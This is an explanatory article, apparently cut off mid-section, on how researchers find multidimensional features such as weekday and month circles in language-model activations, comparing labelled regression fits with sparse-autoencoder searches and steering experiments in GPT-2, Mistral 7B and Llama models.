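# Fitting expected shapes to labelled activations, and searching for multidimensional features without labels

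## Two ways to find a shape in a network's activations

A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. In Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. Vision models compute similar vectors for patches of an image. A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, so the activations from a body of text form a cloud of points, and parts of that cloud have recognisable shapes. For instance, the points for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order.

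Researchers have two ways to find such shapes in a network's activations. In a *labelled fit*, they sort the activations by a known variable, such as the day, and fit a shape they chose beforehand. In a *label-free search*, they look for any kind of structure in the unsorted activations, then work out what it represents.

### Directions, and concepts that need more room

Most work on activations starts from a simpler picture, the *linear representation hypothesis*, in which each concept is a direction in the space of activations. For example, one direction stands for "this text is in French", and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the network represents French. An activation is then a sum of many such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The space has room for far more directions than it has dimensions, provided that they are nearly at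 right angles to each other and only a few are active at a time. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*.

Chris Olah points out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that every feature has a single dimension. The second is that features add up when they occur together and grow longer as they become more intense. Olah thinks the second claim is much more fundamental, and a feature with several dimensions can satisfy it.

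Days of the week show why a network might need a multidimensional feature. If the days lie in order along one direction, Monday and Sunday are farthest apart, even though they are adjacent in the week. A second dimension lets the days form a circle. The circle may come from patterns in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry governs the geometry of word embeddings (the vectors that simpler models assign to words), with months on a circle and historical years on a curve. A researcher can therefore often guess the shape before measuring anything, but the shape may be there because of the statistics of language, whether or not the network computes with it.

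A feature that looks two-dimensional may be two one-dimensional features that happen to occur on the same inputs. To distinguish these cases, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a *feature* as a function that assigns a point in one or more dimensions to some of the inputs. The feature is active on those inputs. It is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Otherwise, it is *irreducible*.

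Latitude and longitude, taken as independent coordinates, are reducible because a place's latitude gives no information about its longitude, so nothing is lost by treating them as two features. (For real cities this is an idealisation, since land is not spread evenly over the globe.) Dog breeds are reducible because each breed can have its own direction, and representing any one dog takes only one of them. A circle can't be split in either way. On the circle x² + y² = 1, a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 leaves only 0.8 and −0.8 for the vertical one, so the coordinates depend on each other. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because a circle looks the same from every angle. The circle also can't be split into separate directions like the breeds, because no part of it lies along a straight line.

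Real activations never meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two scores that measure how reducible a feature is. Seven exact points are an awkward case, since a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Olah, in a note for Anthropic, suggests continuity as a further criterion. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one multidimensional feature rather than several separate ones.

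These shapes are usually called *manifolds*. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines a manifold strictly, as the set of points produced by a continuous map that sends each value of a concept to its own point in activation space. An interval of years becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and a map of a country becomes a sheet. Any of these may twist through more dimensions than the concept has. Most authors use the word more loosely. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, admit in a footnote that the word is "partly hope" and say they use it for any curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie.

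### The labelled fit

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model represents the days of the week on a circle. She first numbers the days, from a = 0 for Monday to a = 6 for Sunday. Then she writes *template prompts*, sentences that are identical except for the day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) uses 20 templates, such as "On {day}, she missed her train.", for a total of 140 prompts across the seven days. Any difference between two activations from the same template comes from the day, because nothing else in the sentence changes.

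She runs the prompts through the model and records the activation at one layer and one token, such as the name of the day or the last token of the sentence. The average activation over all prompts with the same day is that day's *centroid*. Many plots of "the weekday circle" show only these seven centroids.

The fit also needs a target, which is the spot on an ideal shape where each label ought to land. For a circle, day a goes to (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7). Monday sits at (1, 0), each later day is a seventh of a turn further on, and one step past Sunday leads back to Monday. A regression then looks for the linear map P that brings the activations as close as possible to their targets:

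$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_j \left\| P'\,W x_j - \begin{pmatrix}\cos(2\pi a_j/7)\\ \sin(2\pi a_j/7)\end{pmatrix} \right\|^2$$

Here x_j is the activation from prompt j and a_j is its day. The matrix W comes from *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Engels and colleagues keep the first five directions, so W turns each activation into five numbers and P turns those five into two.

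The reduction to five dimensions is meant to avoid overfitting. Seven centroids in a space of 4,096 dimensions will almost always be linearly independent, so some linear map sends them exactly to any seven targets, including points on a circle with the days in alphabetical order. With five dimensions, P has only ten coefficients to fit fourteen target coordinates, so a good fit is some evidence of circular structure in the activations.

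The last step is to score the fit, preferably on data not used in fitting. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, followed this procedure with a flat map as the target. They recorded Llama-2's activation at the last token of each of 39,585 place names, then used *ridge regression*, which penalizes large coefficients, to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. Their score was R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions explain. On held-out places, the largest model reached 0.911 for the world and 0.359 for points of interest in New York City.

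A fitted shape can come from the labels even when the held-out score is high. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a network that has one direction for each country and nothing finer. A regression can weight each country's direction by that country's latitude and longitude, which places every city at the centre of its country. The result looks like a map of the world, although the network represents only country membership and the labels supplied the geography. To test for this, they removed one whole country at a time from the fit. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to its true position than its own prediction does, with 0.5 as chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The regression tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. They call this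 weak evidence that the network represents the spatial layout itself, and they concede that a hierarchy of membership features that cut across national borders could produce the same result.

A more basic worry is that a linear readout may succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two known coordinates through fixed random functions and then through a small untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. When they instead predicted the activations from the coordinates, R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The coordinates were present in both networks, but they explained only a small share of the variation in the untrained network's activations.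 This reverse test is also linear, so a concept that follows a curve scores badly on it. For weekdays, a fair version would have to use the cosine and sine of the day rather than its number.

### The label-free search

A label-free search begins with activations from ordinary text, without sorting them by day or anything else. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, used activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public text collection. Each activation mixes subject matter, grammar, language and much more. A weekday circle makes up a tiny part of the total variation, so PCA on all the activations would not reveal it.

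The researcher therefore trains a *featurizer*, a learned method that splits each activation into parts. The commonest is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Its training minimises

$$\min_{E,\,D} \sum_x \left( \| x - D z \|^2 + \lambda R(z) \right), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E x)$$

The encoder matrix E turns the activation x into a list z with one entry per *latent*. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, so each latent is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of D is the *decoder direction* of one latent, and Dz, the sum of those directions weighted by the entries in z, is the rebuilt activation. The term ‖x − Dz‖² measures the rebuilding error. R(z) grows as more latents become active (in the simplest case it counts them), and λ sets how much rebuilding error to accept in exchange for keeping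 one more latent off. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries in z. The autoencoders of Bhalla and colleagues had eight or sixteen times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, with 64, 128 or 256 of them active at once.

Nothing in this objective refers to a shape, and a circle does not come out of it in one piece. Engels and colleagues explain why. Two latents could in principle span the plane of the weekday circle, but most points on the circle would then need both of them active. The penalty favours a larger set of latents in which each covers a stretch of the circle by itself. One latent may respond to Monday and another to Friday, and neither looks like part of a circle. The search has to put the pieces together:

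1. Group the latents. Engels and colleagues compare decoder directions: they link each pair whose directions are similar enough and treat every connected set as a group. Another option is to group latents by when they are active.
2. Rebuild the activations from one group at a time, with all other latents set to zero, and discard the inputs on which no latent in the group is active.
3. Look at the shape of what is left, usually by plotting it along a few PCA directions. The two scores for reducibility can rank the groups so that nobody has to inspect a thousand plots in random order.
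4. Name the shape by reading the tokens that the points came from. If they are all weekdays, and they run in calendar order, it is the weekday circle.

The last step in this list again depends on what a person expects to find. Engels and colleagues describe manual inspection as looking for known structures, "e.g. circles". A person can easily recognise a circle of weekdays, but may miss a curved surface in four dimensions whose points come from assorted legal phrases, even when it is in the output.

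The featurizer also introduces assumptions. A sparse autoencoder describes activations using straight directions, which makes it an odd choice for finding curves. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) replaces the single set of directions with a collection of local regions, each with a few directions of variation of its own. Searching without labels can also produce artefacts, whatever the featurizer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, like labelled probes, can give plausible-looking results on networks whose weights are still random.

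### Four choices

The labelled fit and the label-free search are two extremes. A researcher can choose the variable, the inputs, the shape and the score in advance, but in many studies researchers choose only some of these and infer the rest from the data.

PCA on template prompts assumes where to look for a feature but not what shape it has, though it is the method most often mistaken for a search without assumptions. Bhalla and colleagues ran it on prompts about ages, temperatures, days and colours and obtained smooth curves and surfaces without fitting the points to a target shape. But the prompts vary in little besides the concept, so the concept is bound to dominate the first few components. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, note that PCA fails when the feature does not lie along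 the directions of greatest variation. Their own method uses the labels to test a list of candidate shapes. For each candidate, it specifies how far apart any two labels should be, fits a linear map to reproduce those distances, and measures the mismatch on held-out data.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, assume less about the shape. They compute a centroid for each answer to questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and draw a smooth curve, a *cubic spline*, through the centroids. The curve can take whatever shape is needed to pass through them. But the method always produces a curve, and a closed spline through seven points is a loop by construction. Gupta and colleagues stress that the curve between the centroids is interpolated.

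Modell's method uses labels to specify a variable, then learns from the data what the activations encode about it. An ordinary regression predicts a fixed target, such as the year z, whereas Modell's probe fits a function f and a linear readout of the activations x together, so that f(z) and w·x + b agree as closely as possible. Requiring f to have mean zero and variance one rules out the trivial solution in which everything is zero, and a penalty keeps f smooth. The probe then repeats the search for further functions unrelated to the earlier ones. In tests on Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, some of the functions were easier to predict than the year itself. After a rotation, they picked out decades, even though the labels were plain dates with no mention of decades.

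| Method | Variable | Inputs | Shape | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular regression (Engels and colleagues) | fixed | template prompts | fixed: a circle | distance to the target points |
| Candidate distances (Tiblias and colleagues) | fixed | template prompts | one of seven candidates | mismatch of distances on held-out data |
| Spline through centroids (Wurgaft and colleagues) | fixed | template prompts | any smooth curve through the centroids | match between distances along the curve and distances between the model's outputs |
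| Learned functions (Modell) | fixed | names with known dates or places | learned, within a smoothness limit | R² on held-out data |
| PCA on templates (Bhalla and colleagues) | fixed through the prompts | template prompts | open | variation captured, then inspection |
| Groups of latents (Engels and colleagues) | open | ordinary text | open | rebuilding error and sparsity, then reducibility scores or inspection |

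### What "found" and "missed" can mean

When researchers report finding a shape in a network, they may mean that activations from their own prompts have that shape, that activations from ordinary text have it too, or that the network uses the shape to compute its output. Each claim needs separate evidence. Gupta and colleagues found their circle using prompts built from templates. To learn where the activations for weekdays lie in natural writing, they had to collect 49,678 short excerpts, each ending in the name of a day, from FineWeb, a large set of web pages.

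Evidence that a network uses a fitted shape requires an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes an activation while the network runs and measures how the output changes. Engels and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation's position on the fitted circle from one day to another, replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. *Steering* is an intervention that moves an activation along a chosen direction or path. Without such a test, a good prediction does not imply that the network uses what the regression reads out, as Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own maps. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle where they enter the prompt, but computes "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition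 it uses for ordinary numbers.

A label-free search can miss a shape because the text held too few examples, because the featurizer split it across too many latents, or because nobody recognised it in the plot. A labelled fit misses every variable that nobody thought to label. It can also miss part of how the network represents a labelled variable, since a regression onto a circle keeps two coordinates and discards the rest. In a note for Anthropic, Olah warns that the discarded part may not be noise, because a network that has to distinguish neighbouring values may fold the shape through extra dimensions, and a clean picture in the first few components would leave those folds out.

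## Days, months and years in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues used both methods to look for the same concepts. They searched without labels in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Mistral 7B, a larger open model from the French company Mistral AI. They also fitted circles to labelled activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and tested whether the models use them. For the days of the week, they used both methods at the same layer of Mistral 7B, so the fitted circle can be compared directly with the one the search found.

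### Grouping the latents

For GPT-2, they used a sparse autoencoder that Joseph Bloom had trained on layer 7, with about 25,000 latents. They compared latents by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Then they used *spectral clustering* to divide the latents into 1,000 groups. This algorithm builds a network with stronger links between more similar latents, and searches for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the outside.

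This grouping should keep the latents for a circle together. Each latent covering part of the circle resembles its neighbours, so a chain of similar pairs connects even latents on opposite sides. To test this, Engels and colleagues made artificial activations in ten dimensions, with every point on one of two circles in separate planes. They trained an autoencoder with 64 latents on these points, and the clustering sorted the latents correctly by circle. The test was easy in one respect, because they told the algorithm to make two groups, whereas nobody knows the right number for a real model.

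For Mistral 7B they trained their own autoencoders on more than a billion tokens, with 65,536 latents each. Spectral clustering required too much computation for that many latents, so they wrote a simpler procedure that links each latent to the two others closest to it in direction, removes links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treats each connected set as a group. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 groups of 2 to 1,000 latents.

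The groups depend on the cut-off, which is 0.5 here. A much lower value merges nearly all the latents into one group, and a much higher value puts every latent in a group of its own. The day group appears over a range in between, which the authors consider reasonably stable. However, they found this range by comparing the groups at each setting with the day group they had already found. Someone searching for an unknown shape would have no known group to compare against when choosing the cut-off.

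They then rebuilt and plotted the activations for one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the 20th century stood out, each arranged in order around a circle. The full shape is closer to a cone, because the first PCA direction tracks how strongly the group is active and the circle gets wider as that activity increases. The circle usually appears in the second and third directions, and the authors say they plotted whichever directions show it most clearly.

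### Two scores for a group

Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a group is with two scores, one for each way a feature can be reducible.

The *separability index* deals with independent parts, such as idealised latitude and longitude. If a group combines two independent features, some rotation of the axes will line up with them, and one coordinate will then give no information about the other. *Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much one coordinate reveals about the other. The index is the lowest value that any rotation R achieves, where a and b are the two coordinates after the rotation:

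$$S(f) = \min_{R}\, I(a;b), \qquad I(a;b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In practice, they rotate a two-dimensional plot through 1,000 angles. At each angle they lay a 40-by-40 grid over it, count the points in each cell to estimate the probabilities, and compute the sum. They keep the smallest result. A value near zero means the feature separates into independent parts, and a high value means no rotation makes the coordinates independent.

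The *ε-mixture index* deals with parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds with one direction each. In a plot of two such breeds, every point for one breed has a coordinate of zero along the other breed's direction, so a large share of the points falls on a single straight line. The index is the largest share of points that any narrow straight band can capture:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E\left[(v \cdot f + c)^2\right]}\right)$$

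The direction v and the offset c define a line. The square root is the typical distance of the points from that line, and the band extends ε times this distance on either side of it, with ε = 0.1. An optimiser searches for the line whose band holds the most points. If half the points lie on one axis and half on the other, a band along either axis holds at least half of them. A perfectly even ring scores much better, because its fullest band, which runs just inside the ring's edge, holds only about 22% of the points.

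An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index. In the plane of its second and third PCA directions, the weekday group in GPT-2 has a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. This mixture index is more than double that of points spread evenly around a ring, probably because the weekday points cluster around seven days, so a band through two clusters contains a large share of them. Both scores are still better than those of a typical group.

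### How the circles came to light

For each of the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, Engels and colleagues computed both indices in four planes (PCA directions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5) and averaged them over the planes. They then ranked the groups by S × (1 − M). The days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They also ranked the groups by each index separately and gave each group the better of its two positions. In this second ranking, the days came 8th, the months 105th and the years 12th.

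These are good positions out of 1,000, but the authors had found the circles by eye before checking where they ranked. A researcher who relied on the second ranking would have had to look at more than a hundred groups before reaching the months. The averaging may be part of the reason, since a clean circle in one plane counts for only a quarter of the result.

The groups that outrank the days are harder to assess. The authors promise plots of the top 20 groups in their main text, but their appendix shows only the top eleven, which leaves out the months and years. They coloured the points first by the token each came from, which gave clear patterns in every group, and then by the token that followed. They comment on only two groups besides the weekdays, a "such" group and a "B" group. In those, the points also clustered to some degree by the following token, which may mean that the activations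 encode the model's prediction of the next token. They do not identify a circle or any other named shape in the eight groups that scored higher than the days.

A high score doesn't guarantee an interpretable shape, because neither formula measures how simple or orderly a shape is. Any tangled cloud of points will score well if its coordinates are dependent and it has no dominant line.

One of the authors described the inspection more fully in a LessWrong discussion under Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). The author plotted only the 500 GPT-2 groups whose members were most similar on average, but still had to look at thousands of interactive panels, and most of the groups did not seem interesting. In Mistral 7B, the authors inspected about 2,000 groups, and only the days and the months clearly stood out. They had also tried grouping latents by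 how often they are active together, but found nothing interesting. Grouping by cosine similarity can also miss shapes, because the latents that cover a shape need not all point in similar directions.

Mendel objects that the researchers found circles because they were already familiar with them. Earlier work had shown that small networks trained on addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, place numbers on a circle, "so we were primed to spot this kind of thing". This is the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. A commenter replied that a circle is essentially the only non-trivial way to represent such addition, so circles ought to be common whether or not anyone looks for them. That is a good reason to believe in the circles, but it doesn't help with the shapes that people overlooked. Another commenter noted that all the plots were flat slices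 of spaces with up to five dimensions, and that a four-dimensional cube can look like a circle in some slices.

Engels and colleagues write that it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable multidimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups, most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few to find. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, but every feature they did recognise represents a familiar sequence, such as days, months or years.

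### Moving a model around the circle

GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic, so it couldn't be used to test whether a model uses its circles. On 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", it answered 8 correctly, about as many as random guessing among the seven days would get. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 prompts about months, GPT-2 answered 10 correctly, Mistral 7B 125 and Llama 3 8B 143. GPT-2 has clear circles for both days and months but no apparent ability to calculate with them, so usefulness for arithmetic can't be the only reason the circles exist.

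Engels and colleagues therefore ran the intervention described earlier on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They moved the activation at the day token to another day on the fitted circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. They used 49 weekday prompts and moved each to the six other days, for 294 interventions. Without the averaging, the rest of the activation would still have contained the original day, and the model might have used it.

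They measured the outcome in *logits*, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the prompt asks for two days from Monday and they move Monday to Thursday. The old answer is Wednesday and the new one is Saturday. They subtract the new answer's logit from the old answer's. A negative result means that Saturday now has the higher logit, so lower is better. An average of −2.58, for instance, corresponds to a new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one.

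In the early layers of both models, changing the position on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing the top five PCA directions, but that comparison favours the circle, because the five-direction intervention left the old day in the rest of the activation. The interventions lose their effect around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt, so changing the day at its original position comes too late.

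In Mistral 7B they also tried positions off the circle, moving the activation over a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius. They recorded which day the model favoured as its answer at each position, and conclude from the pattern that the model reads the day from the angle. The interventions don't show how the model then does the addition, which need not take place on the circle, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* found for Llama-3.1-8B.

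### The fitted circle against the plane from the latents

In the paper's most informative experiment, Engels and colleagues tested whether the plane they had found by grouping latents would work as well in an intervention as the circle they had fitted with labels. They used layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the only layer of that model for which they had groups.

For the *fitted circle*, they took the top five PCA directions of the activations from the calendar prompts and fitted a circle within them. For the *latent plane*, they took the second and third PCA directions of the weekday group, which came from ordinary text. The days formed a clear circle when they projected the calendar-prompt activations into this plane. They then fitted a circle inside the plane in the usual way, so the labels determined which angle stood for Monday but did not affect the choice of plane.

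They tested both at layer 8, and then reused both, unchanged, at neighbouring layers. Nearby layers should represent the days in much the same way, because each layer adds its output to the activation that it receives instead of building a new one. These are the average logit differences:

| Source of the circle | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle fitted at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
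| Latent plane from layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the fitted circle worked somewhat better than the latent plane. At layer 6, the fitted circle had practically no effect, and on average the model was as likely to give the old answer as the new one. The latent plane made the new answer about ten times as probable as the old one at layer 6, a slightly better result than at the layer it came from. A new circle fitted at each layer performed a little better than the latent plane throughout, so layer 6 does contain a usable circle that the labelled method can find.

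This looks like overfitting. The regression could use any combination of five directions that sorted the days correctly in 49 nearly identical sentences at layer 8. Part of that combination was presumably a real, stable representation of the day, and part was specific to those sentences and that layer. The intervention at layer 8 could not distinguish the two, since it used the same prompts and layer as the fit. Moving two layers was enough to reveal the difference. The authors call the result "intriguing evidence" that the autoencoder finds truer features than the circular regression, or at least more robust ones.

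The evidence is suggestive, but the two methods differ in more than the use of latents. The latent plane came from widely varied text and has two dimensions, while the fitted circle came from 49 prompts and could draw on five. Either difference, rather than the autoencoder, might explain the robustness. A labelled fit to weekdays in ordinary text, restricted to two PCA directions, would be the natural control, but the comparison doesn't include one. The experiment also covers only one concept in one model.

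### How freely seven points fit a circle

The reduction to five PCA directions was meant to stop the regression from fitting every possible order of the days, but it helps less than it seems to. The centroids of the seven days can vary around their average in at most six independent directions, so five is only one short of the number that would allow a perfect fit for every order.

Only 12 of the 14 target coordinates are free, because points evenly spaced around a circle average zero in both coordinates. A linear map from five directions to two has ten coefficients. If the days differ along all five directions, the regression's expected R² on a random target is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83.

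The same result follows from geometry. The seven days' values for either coordinate of the circle, horizontal or vertical, average zero, so they form a vector in a six-dimensional space. The regression reproduces the part of this vector that lies in the five available dimensions and misses the part along the sixth. Over all possible orders of the days, the vector has on average one sixth of its squared length along each dimension, so the regression misses one sixth on average. The horizontal and vertical coordinates each account for half of the variation around the circle, and their vectors are at right angles, so one missing dimension can remove at most half of the total variation. R² therefore cannot fall below 0.5 for any order of the days.

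An R² of 0.9 for a weekday circle may therefore be weak evidence of a circle. The proper baseline is the same regression on scrambled days, which takes seconds to run. If the days differ along k directions, the expected R² for a random order is k/6. That is five sixths for five directions but only one third for two, so a close fit inside a plane, such as the latent plane, is much stronger evidence than a close fit inside five dimensions.

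This calculation treats each day as a single point, but real activations for individual prompts scatter around their centroids, which lowers R² for every order of the days. In the calendar prompts, some of the five directions also reflect the number of days to add rather than the starting day, as Engels and colleagues note about their PCA plots, so fewer than five may be available for sorting the days. The right baseline for their fit is therefore below 5/6, and finding its value would require a test with scrambled labels.

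Testing the fit on new sentences does not expose the problem. If the new sentences contain the same seven words, the activation for "Tuesday" will fall near the Tuesday centroid, and the regression will map it to the position it learned for Tuesday. The fit will therefore pass this test just as easily if the days were placed around the circle in a scrambled order.

A researcher can test whether the days lie on a circle in calendar order by fitting the regression to six days and checking where it places the seventh. With five directions and a constant offset, the regression can fit the six days exactly in any order, so that fit is not evidence for the calendar order. If the days do lie on a circle in that order, the seventh should land in the gap between its neighbours, whereas with an arbitrary order it will usually land somewhere else. The researcher can repeat the test leaving out each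 of the other days.

This kind of test is routine with more values. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) fitted wave-shaped patterns to activations for the numbers from 0 to 999, then tested them on numbers left out of the fit to measure generalisation rather than memory. In most cases, their readouts identified the number correctly more than 90% of the time. Withholding 100 of 1,000 numbers would leave 900 for the fit, but withholding one day of the week leaves only six, so the result may be noisy.

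### Results that do not depend on the fit

Calendar order is stronger evidence when the search was not designed to find it. Seven points can go around a circle in 6! = 720 orders, or 360 if mirror images count as the same order, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar. As Mendel stresses, the order is the real finding about the weekday group, since the latents for days were bound to resemble each other but did not have to be in calendar order.

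Looking at several plots raises the chance of a false discovery. Four PCA directions give six planes, and if weekday order in any of them would have counted as a discovery, the chance of finding it by accident is as much as 1 in 60, which is not remarkable in a search through hundreds of groups. Twelve months have almost 20 million circular orders, so no realistic number of plots would be likely to produce calendar order by accident. This makes the month circle the stronger discovery, even though it came last of the three in both rankings. Either circle could still come from the statistics of language rather than from anything the model computes.

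Several results from Engels and colleagues avoid the problem of the free fit because they involve no circular target. The clearest case is the groups of latents in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The PCA plots of the calendar prompts are another. In many but not all layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the activations at the day token form a circle when plotted along their two directions of greatest variation.

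They also found a circle for the answer, at the last token of the prompt. It is not visible in an ordinary PCA plot, because the starting day and the number of days to add dominate the activations there. So they predicted each activation at layer 25 of Mistral 7B with a regression on the starting day and the number, both treated as unordered categories, and subtracted the prediction. In this step they used the labels to remove the two known influences, without specifying a shape for what was left. When they plotted the remainder along its top two PCA directions, the prompts formed a very clear circle according to their answers.

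The interventions only partly solve this problem. They show that the model reads the day from the fitted plane, which a regression score can't show, but they are weak evidence for the order of the days within it. If a circle with the days in scrambled order fits the centroids well, its point for Thursday also contains much of what distinguishes Thursday from other days, and the model may respond to it correctly. The paper's baselines don't include a scrambled circle, so nobody knows how well one would do. The evidence for the order is stronger in the latent plane, because the circle was visible there before any fitting and the plane kept its effect at another layer.

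The search also found words that a labelled fit would have left out, because nobody had listed them as values of the variable. In Mistral 7B, the weekday group contains points for the word "weekend", which lie between Saturday and Sunday. The month group contains the seasons, with "winter" between December and January. These positions suggest that the stretches between neighbouring days and months have meaning in the model, although Gupta and colleagues found those stretches empty when they looked only at the names of the days.

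## Is the weekday circle a continuous ring?

In Mistral 7B, the activations for the day names cluster at the corners of a heptagon, and Engels and colleagues remarked that nothing lies between neighbouring corners. Words such as "weekend" only add more points to the circle. Researchers draw the line that joins the corners in a plot, and it describes the model only if positions along it represent something, such as late Monday evening or uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday.

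A circular arrangement does not imply that such in-between values exist. Karkada and colleagues derived such circles from how often the names occur together, without assuming any values between them.

### From seven points to a curve

Engels and colleagues looked for points between the days by using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer 30 activations of Mistral 7B onto the plane in which the activations for the day names alone vary most. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They concluded that the model can put intermediate times in their expected places, which would mean the circle represents time and not just seven names.

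Wurgaft and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B along their spline, which joins the centroids for the seven answers to weekday questions. At layer 28, they replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with each of 50 successive points on the spline and recorded each day's probability as the next token. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted steadily to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line between the same endpoints, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. To measure the difference, they drew a second curve through the model's average outputs for the seven answers and added up the steered outputs' distances from it. The average total was 0.34 for the spline and 0.93 for the straight line.

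Part of this result follows from the construction. The spline runs exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to favour Tuesday and then Wednesday along the way. The straight line misses both. A chain of straight segments from one centroid to the next would have been a fairer comparison, since it passes through the same centroids without the curve, but the spline is compared only with the single straight line.

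Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve. For weekdays, they computed it from the seven centroids plus 84 interpolated points, four for each pair of days. The interpolated points lie on the two splines by construction, so the correlation mostly measures how well the splines agree.

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the company's summary of its study, describes the data as seven clusters in a circle and the curve as a way to model them. In the paper's theory, the curve also marks where natural activations are dense, which is why steering along it is supposed to give natural outputs. But each of the 49 questions has one of seven answers, so the activations fall in seven clusters, and the paper assumed that activations are also dense between them.

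### Steps at layer 2, a smoother change at layer 28

Gupta and colleagues tested that assumption, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They built the same kind of curve, a *periodic cubic spline*. Each stretch between neighbouring centroids is a cubic polynomial, the stretches meet without kinks, and the last one runs smoothly back into the first. A coordinate u gives the position on the curve, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1/7 and so on. To steer a prompt about day s to position u, they changed its activation a at the day token to

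$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where σ(u) is the point on the spline and c_s is the centroid of day s. For a Monday prompt, u = 1/7 adds the average difference between Tuesday and Monday, and u = 1/14 aims for a point halfway between them.

They steered at layer 2 in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and measured the effect at the final full stop. As they moved along the curve in equal steps, the model's output and its layer-28 activation barely changed near each day, then changed quickly before the next. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

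The number of layers after the intervention accounts for much of this difference. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually moved activations in GPT-2 Large from those of one input to those of another. The measured response had flat stretches with a sudden change between them, and the change became sharper with each layer between the intervention and the measurement. The flat stretches disappeared when they froze the outputs of the MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token's activation separately. Freezing the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference.

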